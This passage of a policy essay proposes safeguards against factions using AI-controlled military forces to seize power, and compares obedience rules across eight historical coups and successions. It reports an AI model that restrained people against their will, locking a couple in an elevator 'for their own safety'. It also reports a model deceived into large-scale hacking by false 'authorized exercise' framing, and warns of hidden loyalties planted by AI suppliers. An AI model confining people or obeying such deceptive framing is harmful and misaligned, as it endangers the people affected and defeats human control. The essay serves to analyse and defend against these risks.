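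Dividing an AI force into separate commands protects against a stolen key or a traitorous general, but not against a trigger that every command recognizes. If ten commands all defer to the constitutional court, all ten will move when the court rules. A state could give the commands different authority conditions, so that some followed the court and others the legislature, but in the 2025 dispute in Madagascar that might have put machines on both sides. Human officers mostly avoid fighting one another, but machines bound to different rules would not have that restraint.

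Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of a shared weakness. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all rely on the same AI project to design and pilot their weapons, because that project could build the same hidden loyalty into all of them. Using several suppliers costs more, and their systems may work together less well.

A faction that holds the presidency could merge the commands before acting and call it a reform. Merging is often more efficient militarily anyway. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate draft of the annual US defense bill would create one command for robotics and autonomous systems. That command would handle doctrine and joint training, while other commands would still use the systems in operations. If commands are divided to prevent coups, merging them should need the same approvals as changing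 a commander.

Another form of containment is to keep human units, which could guard the parliament, the courts and the broadcasters while machines defend the borders. This safeguard does not depend on predicting the faction's method, because human officers can doubt any kind of trigger. But it is expensive, it leaves in place the people who have carried out most coups, and it works only if the machines won't attack the human units. A faction would probably start by replacing the guards' commanders or reducing the number of guards.

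### Several approvals and a public wait

Requiring approval from several issuers makes a force harder to capture but also easier to block, as the cost model showed. This requirement works best against triggers that need only one signature, such as an emergency declaration or an order signed with a stolen key. President Yoon could not have satisfied a rule that required the National Assembly's consent, because the opposition controlled the Assembly.

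The drafters also have to choose whether a court must consent before the force acts or may only veto an order, as Forethought suggests for unlawful ones. A faction that keeps the judges away can stop the force under a consent rule, but under a veto rule it removes the court's check on the force. A state that fears an executive coup should prefer consent for operations at home. For defense against invasion, a veto is safer, since the force can still act if a missile destroys the courthouse.

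Extra approvers add little protection if one party controls them all, so the best approver is probably someone from the opposition, whom the president cannot easily dismiss or persuade. But an opposition could withhold approval from a justified operation to embarrass the government, so requiring its consent makes more sense for sending machines to the capital than for every patrol.

Such safeguards also take time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes to respond to a missile warning, but days or weeks in other crises. A faction would try to get its order treated as urgent, as the senders of forged data requests did. Rules should therefore define urgent orders by what the machines would do, such as shooting down an incoming missile, and not by the danger the sender describes.

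Under a waiting-period rule, the force publishes an order or a change of commander, then waits, perhaps 24 hours, before acting on it. This gives a president time to deny having resigned, a judge time to deny having signed the order, or a legislature time to vote. The rule helps most against a hurried succession, a forged order or an invented emergency.

Beanstalk's waiting period failed because the hostile majority appeared only after it ended. A military rule should therefore start the waiting period when the last approval becomes public, and restart it if the text or any approver changes. Notice of the approvals also has to reach people who are free to object. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, and the same channel could carry these notices to legislators, courts and journalists, including some abroad.

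A faction could respond by detaining the objectors or by preparing everything in advance so that nobody has time to organize. A day would have given objectors enough time in Seoul in 2024 and in Lima in 2022, but not in Togo or Myanmar.

During the wait, the old commander's key would still control the force. A safer rule would let that key be used to direct external defense but not to give the machines new tasks at home.

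### Limits on what anyone can order

Capturing another issuer does not help a faction get around a limit on what AI forces may do. Forethought tentatively proposes a hard line against AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Fully autonomous weapons could operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. If human citizens rebelled, only the human army could respond.

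Such a rule would prevent a massacre, but a takeover may not need one. In Seoul, the plan was to keep legislators out of a building or carry them out, and the army chief had forbidden even blank rounds. Machines that never fire can still lock doors, block roads, jam telephones and guard a corridor. To stop a coup, the limit has to explicitly forbid entering or closing a legislature or court, detaining its members, and cutting their communications.

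The closest existing proposals are in the US Congress. According to Just Security, several Senate bills from 2026 would all bar AI systems from taking part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, monitoring or targeting individuals in the United States, and using lethal force without meaningful human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive the limit on lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system makes no more errors than a human operator would. The Senate's draft defense bill contains the three prohibitions without the waiver, but Liang notes that its protection against domestic surveillance is less specific than in some of the separate bills.

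These prohibitions were not written to stop coups and would do little against the garrison in the opening example. Locking legislators in is not lethal, and a human, the minister, has exercised judgment about it. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill also leaves out semi-autonomous systems, non-lethal systems and systems used for so-called defensive purposes. Some experts told the magazine that the bills' workarounds could make them ineffective. A faction could plausibly describe a unit that guards a parliament as both non-lethal and defensive.

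A faction could get around any content limit by relabeling people as well as machines. Forethought's exception for foreign invaders would give a president a reason to call opponents foreign agents, much as Yoon linked his to North Korea. A faction could also remove protected status by dismissing a speaker, as Togo's assembly did, or by dissolving the chamber. To guard against this, a rule could protect everyone who held a seat at any time in the past year, though that would include some people who had lost their seats fairly.

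A faction can also give the machines false information about the situation. In November 2025, an AI developer disclosed that a state-linked group had convinced a model that its work was part of an authorized defensive exercise. According to the Modern War Institute, the model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organizations. A machine that classifies the parliament as a training site will not recognize the people inside as legislators. A safer rule would include a geographic limit, enforced by a separate program outside the model, that stops machines from entering certain coordinates however the model classifies the site. Attackers can interfere with navigation signals, but they would have to mislead both the model and the separate program.

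These limits have drawbacks. Machines could not help if terrorists took over a parliament, and human police would have to arrest a corrupt legislator. Holland Michel points out a subtler one in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*. When a weapon prevents a person from breaking the law, that person has not chosen to obey it, so the machine's refusal weakens their capacity to comply. If commanders rely on the machines to refuse, they may stop asking whether an order is lawful, and then nobody will notice a bad order that the limits allow.

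### Looking for loopholes before deployment

Forethought and the SocioHack researchers recommend searching a rule for loopholes before it takes effect, which works mainly against the misuse of real procedures. Forethought wants several independent groups to do this because testing has to catch different kinds of failure, such as a rule that doesn't forbid a coup in some situation or machines that follow a good rule badly. If it proves impossible to make the system withstand a determined attacker, the state should deploy it more cautiously.

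Testing proves little if somebody changes the software afterwards, as Beanstalk's auditors said had happened in its case. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training, storing it in several safe places and comparing it regularly with the fingerprint of the system in use. A changed model would produce a different fingerprint. The same check could cover the obedience rule and the list of people the machines recognize, although the list has to change lawfully after every election.

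The main drawback is that this takes time and money, which governments do not always want to spend. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt. But Liang writes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

The search has to run again whenever a much stronger model appears or the constitution changes, because a faction can keep searching too. The search also produces a list of weaknesses that would be very useful to plotters inside the ministry. Splitting the work among rival institutions would keep any one of them from holding the whole list, but it would slow repairs to the rule.

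### Why leaders resist checks on themselves

Torges expects governments to adopt integrity and containment safeguards fairly willingly, because these protect the commander's control from hackers, plotters and faulty machines. Soundness safeguards limit the commander, who usually has to agree to them. Dividing the force can either protect the commander's control or limit it. Presidents will readily accept a division that stops any general from commanding half the machines, but they will be less willing to accept one that also applies to them.

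China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives the authority to launch nuclear weapons only to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In the United States, Hegseth's order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. In June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, Liang reports.

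Congress can impose rules that a president would not choose, but the 2027 defense bill was not yet final in mid-October. The full House had passed its version by then, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared the two at that stage. Liang describes the House version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon than the Senate's.

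Leaders also have legitimate reasons to resist such limits. A commander who needs permission may act too late, and voters will blame the president for losing a city even if someone else withheld consent. Forethought argues that leaders have an interest in binding their successors because they do not know who will hold their office next. It also expects that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so a safeguard could help even if a determined president could eventually remove it. Removing a rule is easier to justify when it is burdensome, which is a reason to prefer a few limits that rarely hinder commanders to an elaborate system that often does.

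### What the force does when a trigger is disputed

Every rule needs a default for when its conditions are unclear. The obvious default, having the machines stand still until the issuers agree, helps whoever already holds the ground, even though it looks neutral. In Antananarivo, a motionless AI force would have left the capital to CAPSAT, the mutinous army unit. This default also rewards anyone who can create a dispute, since blocking a rule can be far easier than taking control of it. A faction with its own battalions might only have to keep a few judges from reaching the court.

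Alternatively, the machines could obey the last undisputed commander. This rule would work well if plotters had just arrested the president, provided the president could still send orders. But it would also keep the machines obeying a president who lost an election and disputed the result. In Seoul it would have kept them under Yoon, whose authority to command was undisputed until the Assembly voted.

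A more promising default gives the machines a few duties that do not depend on who wins the dispute. They would continue to defend the borders, accept no new task at home, and keep the roads to the parliament and the court open. This makes blocking harder, because a faction that wants to prolong the dispute has to stop judges and legislators from meeting. It is also risky, since a guard at the door can decide who gets in, and protection was the pretext in the opening example. It would help if a machine could escort only legislators who ask for it and had to leave when they told it to go. That rule would also have freed the couple whom GPT-4 locked in the elevator for their own safety.

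In some disputes, any activity by the AI forces will be too dangerous, and Forethought recommends an off-switch for these cases. Humans would control it remotely, and simple fixed code would carry out the command, so it would work even if the AI model behaved unexpectedly. But whoever holds the switch can block the whole force at once. Requiring several people to approve its use would slow down a faction, but it would equally slow down officials trying to stop machines that a faction had already captured. Separate switches for each part of the force, controlled by different people, seem a better compromise.

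If the default leaves control of the streets to humans, the state needs human police and soldiers who can keep order there. Without such units, every version of the default favors the side with the most armed supporters.

### Four rules and eight cases

The earlier cases allow a rough test of four simple rules. Under the first, the force obeys whoever the official record shows as president. Under the second, it obeys the highest court. Under the third, it acts only after two of the three branches have publicly approved the same order or commander and 24 hours have passed. Under the fourth, it obeys the recorded president but refuses any action against legislators or judges. If a rule's conditions are not met, the force takes no action.

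The standard is the constitution as it stood before the first disputed step, except where a court that neither side controlled later settled the question. "Wrongful obedience" means carrying out an order, or accepting a commander, that this standard rejects. "Wrongful refusal" means failing to act for an authority that the standard supports. Four cases are contested because courts or serious observers still disagree about the right answer. For these, the table uses the answer the standard favors.

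In June 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras pressed ahead with a poll on rewriting the constitution, although the courts had declared it illegal. The Supreme Court said it had ordered his arrest, but the soldiers who seized him flew him abroad. Congress then heard a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery. It removed him and swore in the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti, in his place. A Honduran truth commission concluded in 2011 that this was a coup, but supporters of the removal still regard it as a lawful succession.

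| Case and question | Right answer | Obey the sitting executive | Obey the highest court | Two branches and 24 hours | Refuse action against legislators or judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea 2024: close the Assembly for Yoon? | No | Wrongful obedience | Right | Right | Right |
| Peru 2022: close Congress for Castillo? | No | Wrongful obedience | Right | Right | Right |
| Togo 2005: obey Faure Gnassingbé? | No | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience |
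| Myanmar 2021: obey Myint Swe as acting president? | No | Wrongful obedience | Right | Right | Wrongful obedience |
| Peru 2019 (contested): enforce Vizcarra's dissolution of Congress? | Yes | Right | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful refusal |
| Honduras 2009 (contested): obey Micheletti? | No | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience |
| Bolivia 2019 (contested): obey Áñez? | No | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience | Right | Wrongful obedience |
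| Madagascar 2025 (contested): obey Randrianirina? | No | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful obedience | Right | Wrongful obedience |
| Total errors | | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Some of these results depend on what counts as a branch's approval. Togo's constitution has a president take the oath before the Constitutional Court, and the table assumes that the machines would treat this as the court's approval of Faure. If they did not, the rule of obeying the court and the rule requiring two branches would both have given the right answer. In Madagascar, the Assembly voted to remove the president, but the court alone chose the colonel, so no two branches had approved him. In Bolivia, the Senate that chose Áñez had no quorum, so its vote does not count as a branch's approval.

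The rule of obeying the executive does worst because the executive on record was usually either the plotter or the plot's beneficiary. The court rule works if judges have not yet ruled, but fails if they have sided with the winners. The limit on action against legislators and judges would have protected the parliaments in Seoul, and in Lima in 2022, but it does not determine who commands the force. In Myanmar, machines under this limit would have accepted the generals' acting president but refused to confine elected members to their guesthouses.

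The rule requiring two branches and 24 hours makes the fewest errors, but the sample is biased toward rules that make the machines reluctant to act. The machines should refuse in seven of the eight cases, so a force that never obeyed anyone would make only one error and beat all four rules, even though it would be useless in an invasion. A sample of lawful successions that needed quick protection, such as Joyce Banda's in Malawi, would have the opposite bias.

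If the answers in all four contested cases were reversed, obeying the highest court would become the best rule, with one error (Togo), while the rule requiring two branches would still have three errors. This result is partly circular, because a court had endorsed the outcome in three of those cases, so reversing the answers largely means accepting the courts' view.

None of these plotters was trying to satisfy the rules in the table. Madagascar's colonel could probably have obtained a second vote from the Assembly, which had just removed his predecessor, and so met the two-branch rule a day later. Castillo and Yoon could not have obtained one because their legislatures opposed them. This suggests that requiring a second branch helps mainly where elections have given different groups control of the branches.

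Combining the two-branch rule with the limit on action against legislators and judges would make some of the errors in the table easier to reverse, though it would not reduce their number. In Togo the machines would still have accepted Faure, but he could not have used them to keep the deputies out of the assembly on February 21, when they met to restore the old constitution.
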